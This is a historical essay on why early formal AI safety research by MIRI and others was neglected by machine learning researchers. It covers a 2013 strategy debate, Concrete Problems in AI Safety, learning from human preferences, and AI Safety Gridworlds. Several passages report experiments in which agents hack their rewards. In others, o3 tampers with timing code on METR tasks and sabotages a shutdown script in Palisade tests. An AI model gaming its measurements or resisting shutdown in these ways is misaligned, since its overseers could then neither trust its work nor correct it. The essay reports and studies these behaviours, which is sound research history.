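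Machine learning also accepted theorems as results. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas more, criticises it for still judging work by benchmark numbers or by formal guarantees in idealised settings. But the theorems that did well in machine learning usually gave other people something to improve. If one paper proves that a method needs a certain number of examples, the next can prove that it needs fewer. Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward-seeker will use the delusion box leaves no such number to improve. The closest equivalent in the safety papers was the list of five requirements for a corrigible agent, which nobody had met. Logicians could work on that, but deciding whether a proposal had succeeded took another argument.

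### The conversation of October 2013

MIRI's leaders heard a version of this complaint well before the reviews of 2016. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met with the critics Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who was then working in biophysics. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arranged the meeting. The transcript is *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell.

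Muehlhauser and Steinhardt disagreed first about when designers need to think about safety. Muehlhauser compared a safe AI to autopilot software, which engineers build quite differently from a program that only has to work most of the time. He expected that the easiest route to AGI would be "some massive kluge" of machine learning and other narrow methods, and that nobody who had thought about safety from the start would build that. Steinhardt said that the more technical work people have done on safety, the later in the process they can add it.

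Amodei asked whether a safe AI could include a hypothetical Google vision system, built by statistical learning, that was about as good as the human visual cortex but whose exact workings nobody could explain. Yudkowsky said that he was basically happy with that, as long as the system only formed beliefs and made no decisions. He worried about the part of an AI that sets its policies and rewrites its own code, because an error there can permanently change the system's purpose. The risk also accumulates. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting that purpose, the chance of it surviving a hundred rewrites would be about 37%. So he wanted something close to proof for that part and was content with probabilities elsewhere. He did not hope to prove theorems about the outside world, and said that first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, was a poor fit for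 it.

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistics. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted statistical guarantees for the cases they cover. If someone draws from the same barrel a thousand times without a failure, the next draw will very probably be fine too, but an AI that has become far more capable is no longer drawing from that barrel. He imagined an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. While it can do that only by making people happy, people see it make them happy 10,000 times in a row. Once it is powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covers everything in smiley faces.

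Amodei and Steinhardt thought this was a very strangely built AI. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, so a system that can't cope with change will break long before it is dangerous. Amodei suggested that an AI's safety may be somewhat correlated with whether it works at all. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well, and that the programmers were the ones who had misunderstood. He said that "reality doesn't bite back" against a wrong goal, because a wrong goal, unlike a false belief, doesn't lead to wrong predictions that the AI can notice and correct.

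Nothing that existed in 2013 could settle the disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems needed solving, but he wanted to wait. He thought that people would be far better placed to solve them once they had an AI they could "poke", and that pure theory was the wrong way to study them. Yudkowsky did not believe that people could get by with ad hoc fixes unless they knew what an ideal solution looked like.

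Each side also knew little of the other's literature. When Steinhardt described programs that watch an expert drive and infer the driver's goals, Yudkowsky said he hadn't heard of this as a kind of reinforcement learning. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, was 13 years old by then. Yudkowsky also thought that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around", which was hard to dispute a year after AlexNet.

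Steinhardt admitted that he had only skimmed *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, MIRI's main paper on self-modification. The paper's central difficulty is that a system cannot fully trust a successor that reasons as it does. Steinhardt had believed that MIRI saw this as an obstacle on the way to AI, but Yudkowsky said it might never come up in practice. MIRI had chosen the problem because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on.

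MIRI understood that outsiders needed something to work on. Yudkowsky thought he had to solve most of a problem himself before anyone else would take up the rest. Steinhardt agreed that this would attract people, since most of the work for a paper would already be done. Amodei thought it would be enough to explain in English what the problem was and why it mattered. But the papers MIRI made easy to write were for logicians, and a machine learning student needed one with code.

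The discussion ended with Yudkowsky's example of an open problem, which was how to build an agent that modifies itself but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt was somewhat surprised that known techniques didn't solve this, and sketched a machine that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this described the computer but not the agent running on it. The agent could build itself a new computer without the check, or just put its hand in front of the button. Steinhardt agreed that this was a harder problem, but thought it depended on several others that people should work on first. MIRI worked on it anyway, which led to the paper *Corrigibility*.

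### Five problems for a cleaning robot

By 2016 Amodei had moved to Google, and he and Steinhardt had joined Christiano, Olah and two others to write the sort of introduction he had asked MIRI for. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined their subject as accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They said that bringing in superintelligence was unnecessary and tended to make the discussion speculative and vague. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot, and for each problem they propose experiments that a reader could start at once.

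| Problem | What the robot might do | Nearest earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Armstrong's "reduced impact" |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | The delusion box |
| Scalable oversight | Go wrong because people can check its work only rarely | Dewey's value learner, loosely |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Mostly machine learning's own work |
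| Distributional shift | Use factory-strength chemicals in an office | Yudkowsky's change of context, in part |

Amodei and colleagues draw most on the formal papers when they discuss reward hacking. They cite Ring and Orseau, Dewey, Hibbard, and Everitt and Hutter, and note that work on the problem had been mainly theoretical. They propose adding a delusion box, which lets an agent distort its own perceptions, to ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. They prefer a simulated world in which an agent could do this by bending the light around it. In one of their suggested remedies, which resembles Hibbard's, the agent uses its current reward function to score the future it expects from a plan, so a plan to overwrite that function scores badly.

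Ring and Orseau wrote about an ideal agent that was bound to cheat once it was sure enough that it could. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* instead treats wireheading as one of six causes of a much more ordinary problem, familiar to any engineer who has seen staff work to a bad target. For example, a cleaning robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more, so somebody might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

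Armstrong had discussed side effects under the name of reduced impact in 2012. Amodei and colleagues went through the obvious remedies and showed how each goes wrong. A robot penalized for any change from the starting state will also stop other people from changing things. The penalty could instead be measured against what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but suddenly standing still may be dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. Limiting the robot's influence, as information theory measures it, also fails because a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit. In their much simpler first experiment, an agent has to move a block past many vases, arranged differently each time, to test whether it can learn to leave them alone without being told.

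Distributional shift resembles Yudkowsky's worry about a change of context, since both concern systems that work in testing and fail elsewhere. But Amodei and colleagues are mostly concerned with a program that misreads unfamiliar inputs with high confidence, such as a speech recogniser that confidently mistranscribes a noisy recording. In 2013, when Amodei raised the possibility of an AI with built-in misconceptions about the world, Yudkowsky told him it didn't sound "very world-ending". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* took up the part of the problem that machine learning already had statistical methods for.

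*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the off switch one sentence in brackets, which cites Berkeley's work on it and *Safely Interruptible Agents* but not *Corrigibility*. Self-modification and logical uncertainty are not among the paper's five problems. MIRI's papers appear near the end, in a list of related efforts, where Amodei and colleagues call them more philosophical and say that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning. Even so, on a generous count, about one in ten of the paper's 170 references is to formal safety work. Amodei and colleagues had plainly read a good deal of it, and they thank Orseau and Krueger for detailed comments.

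It is hard to say how much of the attention that followed was due to the experiments, because several of these researchers worked at Google or OpenAI and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol only three months earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions Go in its opening sentence. But the best-known follow-up to *Safely Interruptible Agents* used only the part that anyone could run, which suggests that having something to run accounted for at least some of the attention.

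### A backflip from 900 comparisons

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported an experiment on the oversight problem. Agents were trained without seeing the real reward for the task. Instead, people watched pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A second neural network, the reward model, learned from these answers to predict how much people would like anything the agent did, and the agent was trained to maximise this predicted reward. The judging and both kinds of training ran at the same time, so people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour.

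The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers for clip A add up to *R*(A), and those for clip B to *R*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If the network gives clip A a total reward of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. The same formula turns the ratings of two chess players into the odds of a win. If the person picks B, training adjusts the network to shrink the gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most.

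On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but in Q\*bert it never got past the first level. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour and about $25 in computing. They then used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, though nobody had written a reward function for the task.

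One of their checks produced reward hacking by accident. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally went on for ever. This was a deep learning system maximising a faulty reward, though unlike an agent with a delusion box, it couldn't tamper with its senses. They could also test the remedy, which was to keep asking people for comparisons during training.

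The general idea was close to Dewey's 2011 value learner, but Christiano and colleagues don't cite him. Their references include nothing on AIXI or from MIRI, though they describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley game with the paperclips and staples. They must have known of the AIXI and MIRI work, because Leike and Shane Legg had both written theses on AIXI, and Orseau read a draft of the paper. They built on work from machine learning, where people had been training simple agents with human feedback since at least 2009. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that grew out of the experiment, cited Dewey's paper for the idea. By then the method already worked and no longer depended on his paper.

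### Tomatoes, whisky and an off switch

Late in 2017, a group at DeepMind set out to supply the missing benchmark with a set of test tasks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) noted that shared collections of photographs and games had sped up other research, and that AI safety had no comprehensive equivalent. The group included Legg, Orseau and Everitt, who had also written some of the formal papers.

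"AI Safety Gridworlds" presents eight kinds of problem, each in a world of at most 10 by 10 squares. In most of them the agent loses one point for each step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. The agent tries to maximise this reward, but a second score, which it never sees, measures how well it does what the researchers wanted. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, a descendant of DeepMind's Atari program, on every world for a million steps. They ran each 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, which makes the programs look steadier than they were.

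One test recreated the delusion box as a vegetable garden. Each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. If the agent moves to a certain square, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. Both programs learned to stand there, and Leike and colleagues cite Ring and Orseau for predicting this behavior. In another test, which they devised with people at MIRI, a supervisor is present half the time, and the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if the supervisor is there. Both programs learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

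"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested the shutdown problem in a simulated corridor. One square stops the agent half the time, and the agent then stays there losing points until the episode ends. It can prevent this by making a detour to press a button. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong had proved that Q-learning should, but only after the researchers changed the program to learn from the action it was made to take instead of the one it had chosen. Papers in this literature rarely test a theorem on a deep learning program and find that it holds.

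One gridworld contains a flask of whisky. Drinking it earns 5 points, on the way to gold worth 50, but makes the agent act at random 90% of the time from then on. Rainbow drinks it because Q-learning values each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, and so ignores the whisky's later effect. When Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's learning rule with Sarsa, which takes the random actions into account, the agent left the flask alone. The property that makes Q-learning indifferent to the off switch therefore also makes it ignore damage to the agent itself. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem was about interruptions, so someone who took it as a reason to prefer Q-learning would not have learned of this problem from it.

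The programs also had more familiar weaknesses. When the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one square after training, both programs ran straight into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall, and their scores averaged below −70. On an island where they were meant to avoid the water even while learning, both fell in more than 100 times.

An obvious objection to the gridworlds is that the researchers built every hazard themselves. Leike and colleagues expected the programs to fail, since they weren't designed to handle these hazards, and conceded that it can seem unfair to judge an agent by a score it never sees. They also warned that someone could tune a program to pass these particular tests, and that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove its absence. Other researchers still built on the gridworlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which appeared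 at NeurIPS, cites them along with SafeLife, a later and more elaborate set of tests.

But *AI Safety Gridworlds* had far less influence than the human-preferences experiment, although the two came out within six months of each other and share three co-authors. If the formal papers had lacked only a task, a score and free code, the gridworlds should have been the bigger success. Learning from human preferences probably had more influence because it was useful to people who did not care about safety. It let them train a system to do something they could recognise but not specify, and companies later relied on it for their chatbots.

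### Whether anyone could have run the experiments sooner

Defenders of the formal papers can reply that there was little to experiment on before 2016. Amodei and colleagues partly agree, writing that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, and that this may be why the problem had received so little study. The backflip experiment also supports the defenders' case. Earlier experiments on learning from human judgements were limited to small problems, some with only four moving parts to control, until the deep reinforcement learning of 2013 to 2016 made larger ones possible.

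The tomato garden doesn't support them. It is small enough for a program to keep every situation in a table, so the Q-learning of 1992 would have been enough. Finding a way through a grid was already a standard exercise when Ring and Orseau published in 2011, and they or a student of theirs could have built the garden that year.

An experiment in which an agent found the bucket probably wouldn't have made much difference. It would have supported Ring and Orseau's argument that reward-seekers use buckets if somebody provides them, but a sceptic like Littman could have answered that sensible designers won't provide any. A system that finds a loophole nobody put there is more persuasive evidence. There were scattered examples, such as the evolved circuit that ended up working as a radio, and in 2016 OpenAI found that an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners could score well by going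 round in circles instead of finishing the race. Before large models, though, nobody could produce such behaviour on demand and count how often it occurred.

### Two measurements from 2025

METR, an organisation in California that tests AI systems, counted how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming and research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%, at a set of machine learning research tasks called RE-Bench, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a larger set of general software tasks. The most likely reason for the gap is that the model could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. In one case, where the task was to make a program faster, o3 tampered with the timing so that the program seemed fast.

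o3 tampered with the measurement when it could, which is recognisably the behaviour that Ring and Orseau described. This is weak support for their explanation, because o3 received no reward during these tests. It cheated out of a habit left over from training, and the 2011 papers don't discuss habits. METR's result bears more directly on the 2013 argument. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this sort of cheating, it answered no. That supports Yudkowsky against Amodei and Steinhardt, who had doubted that a system could be competent, understand what people meant and still pursue the wrong thing.

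In the same year, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether models would allow a shutdown. It gave them a series of simple arithmetic problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. The models could find and edit the shutdown script. o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they did not. The agent in *Corrigibility* behaves this way when its reward for shutting down is too low. But a plain request prevented most of the sabotage, which would not happen with an agent that only calculated which outcome was worth more.

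Neither experiment needed a theorem. When Palisade announced its results, it traced the prediction to Steve Omohundro, who argued in a 2008 paper containing hardly any mathematics that almost any system with goals would try to protect itself.

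## Where the papers appeared and who wrote them

Omohundro's 2008 paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Dewey, Hibbard, and Ring and Orseau published in later volumes of the same series. Few machine learning researchers went to these meetings, so perhaps they ignored the papers because they never saw them. That would explain the neglect even if no one disliked the topic or the mathematics.

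### How a paper found readers in 2012

In 2012, NIPS took submissions until the start of June. A few anonymous reviewers, many of whom had their own papers at the conference, read each submission over the summer. Authors usually presented accepted papers at an evening poster session in December. Reviewers also told authors which related papers they had failed to cite, so papers that reviewers knew gained citations from people who had never looked for them.

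Ideas also spread when researchers moved between laboratories. In March 2013, a few months after the AlexNet paper, Google hired Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who brought their method with them. Volodymyr Mnih, first author on DeepMind's Atari paper, was another of Hinton's doctoral students. Students who changed laboratories could introduce their new colleagues to the papers they knew and answer questions about them.

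The safety authors mostly lacked these connections. *Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, lists three authors at MIRI and Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute, with an email address at Oxford's philosophy faculty. Neither institute was training doctoral students in machine learning. Hutter's group in Canberra was in effect the exception, since several people who had worked on AIXI went on to work at DeepMind.

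### A count of MIRI's publications

There is no complete record of safety papers from the early years. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, aimed for full coverage only from 2016, because organisations often had no complete records of older work. MIRI's publication list is more useful here, with a total of 43 items under 2014, 2015 and 2016. The table counts each item once, under the most formal venue it ever reached.

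| Venue | Items |
|---|---|
| MIRI's own reports, notes and working papers | 16 |
| Workshops at AAAI, a general AI conference | 6 |
| Journals and magazines | 6 |
| The AGI conference | 4 |
| Preprint only | 4 |
| Book chapters | 3 |
| UAI, on reasoning under uncertainty | 2 |
| ITP, on theorem-proving software | 1 |
| LORI, on logic and rationality | 1 |
| NIPS or ICML | 0 |

Nearly half the items appeared only on MIRI's website or a preprint server. Of the six articles in the journal row, four contain no formal safety research (one is about embryo selection), and the other two reached a journal years later, if at all. The first item on the list from either of the two big machine learning conferences is a 2018 NeurIPS paper by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann.

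The year before this period was more extreme, as none of the 22 items on MIRI's list for 2013 was a conference paper. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, the main paper on self-modification, is still labeled "Draft".

These numbers cover only one institute, the one that produced the most work. Hutter's students did better, with papers at COLT and UAI. But even peer-reviewed papers could go almost unnoticed. In 2016 one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, reviewing the theorem-prover paper, declined to credit it with a central idea, saying the idea was old but had not appeared in peer-reviewed work. Soares pointed out that it had, at the AGI conference of 2014. The adviser was reading MIRI's work closely and still didn't know about the conference paper.

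### Choosing to stay apart

Some of this distance was deliberate. Abram Demski, who was a doctoral student at the University of Southern California when Kruel interviewed him, had been looking for a logic that could serve as a foundation for all reasoning. In about 2009 he emailed Yudkowsky, who wanted to talk by phone before collaborating. By Demski's account, they discussed logic for a few minutes before Yudkowsky argued that AI could cause human extinction and asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, "which meant that we could not work together". Yudkowsky had told him that someone with the right logic might need only a year to build an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence.

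Anyone who believes that should want fewer people to read some results. Demski wasn't sure he had answered rationally. When he later tried to estimate the risk, his calculation only narrowly favoured continuing with AI research.

This is one man's memory of a phone call, and the ban did not last. Demski and Will Sawin of Princeton later wrote up a result from a July 2013 MIRI workshop, which MIRI "finally" released as a technical report, and in 2016 Demski co-wrote *Inductive Coherence* with three others. Secrecy came back later. According to Riedel and Deibel, by 2020 MIRI no longer published its research by default, and apart from blog posts, its only papers dated that year were several-year-old preprints that had reached journals. Secrecy may explain why some work never appeared, but researchers also ignored the dozens of papers MIRI posted publicly on its website.

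Soares gave a different reason for working outside universities. He wrote in 2016 that MIRI's problems were "often an awkward fit for academia", and that this was part of the case for having a non-profit work on them. He hoped that some deep problems were badly suited to the usual methods rather than especially hard. One example from game theory was whether two different programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation. MIRI's researchers answered this with Löb's theorem, a result from logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. A game theorist would not normally use that theorem, and might not recognise the answer as game theory.

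In a public online Q&A in October 2016, a MIRI staff member said that its researchers did little of the teaching, student supervision and committee work that fills a professor's week (MIRI, 2016). They were also under no pressure to publish, and other staff formatted and submitted their papers. This gave them more time to think, but they missed most of the occasions on which academics learn about each other's work, and MIRI had no students to take its ideas elsewhere.

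In its 2016 grant write-up, Open Philanthropy expressed concern about MIRI's "limited engagement with mainstream academia" and said that only one researcher, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning. The advisers who compared the reviewed work to that of an unsupervised graduate student thought a supervised one would have produced considerably more. A supervisor might also have caught some of what annoyed the reviewers. Soares conceded that the notation in the online learning paper was stranger than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

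MIRI did try to publish at a mainstream conference, IJCAI. Before the 2016 reviews, Soares predicted that most outsiders would react like "the IJCAI reviews", which he had already forwarded to Open Philanthropy. He expected them to find *Inductive Coherence* well written and correct, but to wonder whether the mathematics was hard and what problem it was meant to solve. MIRI's list has no paper from IJCAI's main programme in these years, so the conference presumably rejected whatever MIRI had sent. In that case, the obscure venue was partly a result of the neglect, because mainstream reviewers who did not see the point of the work kept it out of a conference where other people might have read it.

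### Whether better venues helped

If venue was the main obstacle, MIRI's few papers at established conferences should have done clearly better than its workshop papers. Citation counts can't show whether they did. The only figure available for any of the main authors comes from Rankless' *Laurent Orseau*, which reports 276 citations across 17 papers but doesn't break them down by paper. It is also incomplete, since *Laurent Orseau* on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists 30 conference papers. The history of particular papers is more informative.

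*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, at ITP in 2015, got the best review of anything MIRI submitted to Open Philanthropy. ITP is a respectable venue for the mathematics, but it is a meeting of people who build proof-checking software, so it was a poor place to find machine learning readers. By Soares's recollection, the paper also left out its AI motivation entirely, so even an enthusiastic reader would not have learned that it had anything to do with AI safety. The follow-up project was by Ramana Kumar, one of the paper's authors, and Soares described it as slow going.

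*Safely Interruptible Agents* and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* both appeared at UAI in 2016, but only the first made the news. Its title page lists Google DeepMind among Orseau and Armstrong's affiliations, and the headlines came from the phrase "big red button" in its abstract. The paper also had results about learning methods that people used, so a famous employer wasn't the only difference.

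Armstrong co-wrote both *Corrigibility* and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which appeared about a year and a half apart and deal with the same worry about off switches. Amodei and colleagues cited only *Safely Interruptible Agents* in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the longer run, though, *Corrigibility*, the workshop paper, did at least as well, which weakens any support the citation gives the venue explanation. Researchers adopted its name for the problem and were still starting from its five requirements in 2026.

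The strongest evidence against venue as the explanation is that papers with hardly any venue still got attention. DeepMind first presented its Atari program at a NIPS workshop in December 2013, alongside a preprint, and Google bought the company the next month. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was only a preprint, but the field already knew its authors, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

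Co-authors seem to have mattered more than conferences. Each of MIRI's three papers at UAI and ITP had an author with standing in the relevant field: Orseau at DeepMind, Leike from Hutter's group, and Kumar, a major contributor to the HOL software. Armstrong's later career fits this pattern. *Armstrong, Stuart*, his page in the ML Anthology index of machine learning papers, lists three publications, at UAI in 2016, NeurIPS in 2018 and IJCAI in 2020. He wrote the first with Orseau and the last with Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg, all of whom had worked at DeepMind.

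Most of the safety ideas that reached machine learning laboratories before 2018 can be traced to somebody who moved between the two groups. Paul Christiano wrote or co-wrote five of the items on MIRI's list between 2013 and 2015, and then co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the backflip experiment. The delusion box appeared in DeepMind's test suite after Orseau, who had helped to invent it, joined the company. By 2024 he, Hutter and Veness were publishing together at ICLR, another major machine learning conference, and at ICML, where *Learning Universal Predictors* took up Solomonoff's theory. AIXI's theorists had reached the venues that machine learning researchers read, about 15 years late. By then they also had large neural networks to run experiments on, so personal connections can't be the whole explanation.

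### Why people now read the blogs

Venue does not seem to have been decisive, since much safety research still bypasses conferences and is no longer obscure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that publishes first on preprint servers, company websites and LessWrong. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, and its main funder is the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy.) Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference.

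Two of the most discussed topics in AI safety research, control and model organisms, rarely appear at machine learning conferences, although the companies that build the largest models work on both. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted 2,328 safety papers at these conferences. Nine were about control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them.

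LessWrong also hosted much of the discussion of formal safety papers in 2012. A post there then reached amateurs, a few philosophers and the occasional graduate student. Today it reaches people who train large models for a living, many of whom know the author. The website itself has changed far less. On this view, people decide what to read largely by who wrote it, which is much of the reason MIRI's technical reports of 2014 lacked readers and a company's blog post now has them.

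But someone well connected inside the safety community may have few connections outside it. In 2023 Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, common answers were that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them and that they did not know how to write machine learning papers. Researchers at MIRI could truthfully have given the same answers in 2014. Researchers in language processing now complain that newcomers from the safety world rediscover methods the field already had. Similarly, Yudkowsky had not heard of inverse reinforcement learning in 2013.

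Affiliation also shapes which work the safety community tracks. When Riedel and Deibel published their database, Jacob Steinhardt, by then a well-known safety researcher, noticed that it included one paper by Dan Hendrycks but left out another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference, he wrote, was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel and Deibel had found papers largely by asking safety organisations for lists, and acknowledged that they had no easy way to follow researchers outside those organisations.

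### What 6,442 recent papers can show

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, is the largest measurement of co-authorship in this area. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers on either AI safety or AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field. Of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

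The separation is real but less complete than it appears from the 83% figure. By the same keyword scores, 51% of those 4,564 authors had published at least a little on both subjects.

Safety and ethics researchers published at the same conferences, including NeurIPS, but that did not make them collaborators. By analogy, a few more MIRI papers at NeurIPS in 2014 might not have done much to connect safety with the rest of machine learning. The analogy is loose, because Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between safety and ethics, while the gap in 2014 was between safety and nearly everyone else in machine learning. They also counted joint authorship, which is weak evidence of whether people read each other's work.

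Their method could not simply be run on the earlier years because, as they acknowledge, it leaves out preprints, technical reports and most smaller conferences. It would miss at least 37 of MIRI's 43 items from 2014 to 2016, and possibly all 43, depending on how it treated the six papers from AAAI workshops.

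## Association with the singularity movement

Before 2013, MIRI published its papers under the name Singularity Institute. Many computer scientists associated the word "singularity" with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who was predicting that people would soon merge with machines and stop dying. A researcher who assumed that a paper from the institute made similar claims could easily have stopped reading. The name may also have hurt outside researchers such as Ring and Orseau, because they wrote about the same subject and the institute's staff cited them.

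### Vinge, Kurzweil and the curves

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Burden traces the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. It caught on after a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who drew on Good and warned that the event might wipe out humanity.

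Kurzweil popularized a much more optimistic version of the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, an exponential trend in technology. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything a person can do by 2029, and people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. He wrote that he took about 250 supplement pills a day to live that long, and he also sold longevity supplements.

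In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often by growing to infinity. For example, 1/(10 − *t*) is 1 when *t* is 9 and 100 when *t* is 9.99, and it has no value when *t* is 10. An exponential curve has no such point. Something that doubles every two years is enormous after a century but still finite. Kurzweil's curves therefore have no singularity in the strict sense, and 2045 is his judgement of when the numbers become overwhelming.

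Good's argument doesn't depend on these curves. An intelligence explosion could begin after chips had stopped improving, as long as one machine was good enough at designing others. Ring and Orseau's argument depends on neither the curves nor the explosion, since it only concerns what an agent does when it can control its own reward signal.

Few outsiders drew these distinctions. The astronomer Martin Rees, in a 2003 book on how civilisation might end, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. He put the movement outside serious science even though he was concerned about catastrophic risks himself, and in 2012 he helped to found a centre in Cambridge to study them.

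### The Singularity Institute changes its name

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Burden, the institute first intended to build a safe advanced AI itself, and later turned to the dangers of AI built by others. From 2006 to 2012 it held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Kurzweil helped to start. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* describes the October 2011 summit in New York, held about two months after Ring, Orseau and Dewey presented their papers at the AGI conference. Hundreds of "singularitarians" came to hear about progress towards 2045, when they expected computers to surpass all of humanity and people to become immortal.

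The institute suspected that its name was putting readers off. In a 2012 LessWrong post, *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, it described a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently didn't read the summary and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, which the summary didn't mention. A friend in Britain never used the word "singularity" when discussing AI risk, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental".

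One reader replied that a prestigious academic had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another asked whether there was evidence beyond anecdotes for such an expensive change. A third thought the institute should worry less about its name than about its people. In a separate discussion, a commenter reported that academics often confused the institute with Singularity University, a business Kurzweil had co-founded that charged about $25,000 for a two-month course. The commenter wanted outsiders to see the institute's work on decision theory as an attempt to solve a hard problem, independent of the other singularity ideas.

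The institute wrote in the same post that it would almost certainly keep its name for another year. But within months, Singularity University bought the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name as part of the deal. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) presents the sale as a chance to concentrate on research. In its January announcement of the new name, MIRI (2013) gave "brand confusion" as the official reason, but added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded "partisan". The most popular suggestion among LessWrong readers had been the Center for AI Safety, a name that a different organisation later took.

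### Boundary-work

AI researchers had a particular reason to avoid people who made bold predictions. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a machine based on Frank Rosenblatt's neural network to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The article forecast that the machine would take about a year to build and cost about $100,000 (Markoff, 2016). Funders lost patience with AI in the 1970s and again around 1990, in what researchers call AI winters. When Krueger, the Montreal student who later argued with Bengio by email, discovered deep learning in 2012, "serious" people avoided calling their own work AI because the term suggested science fiction.

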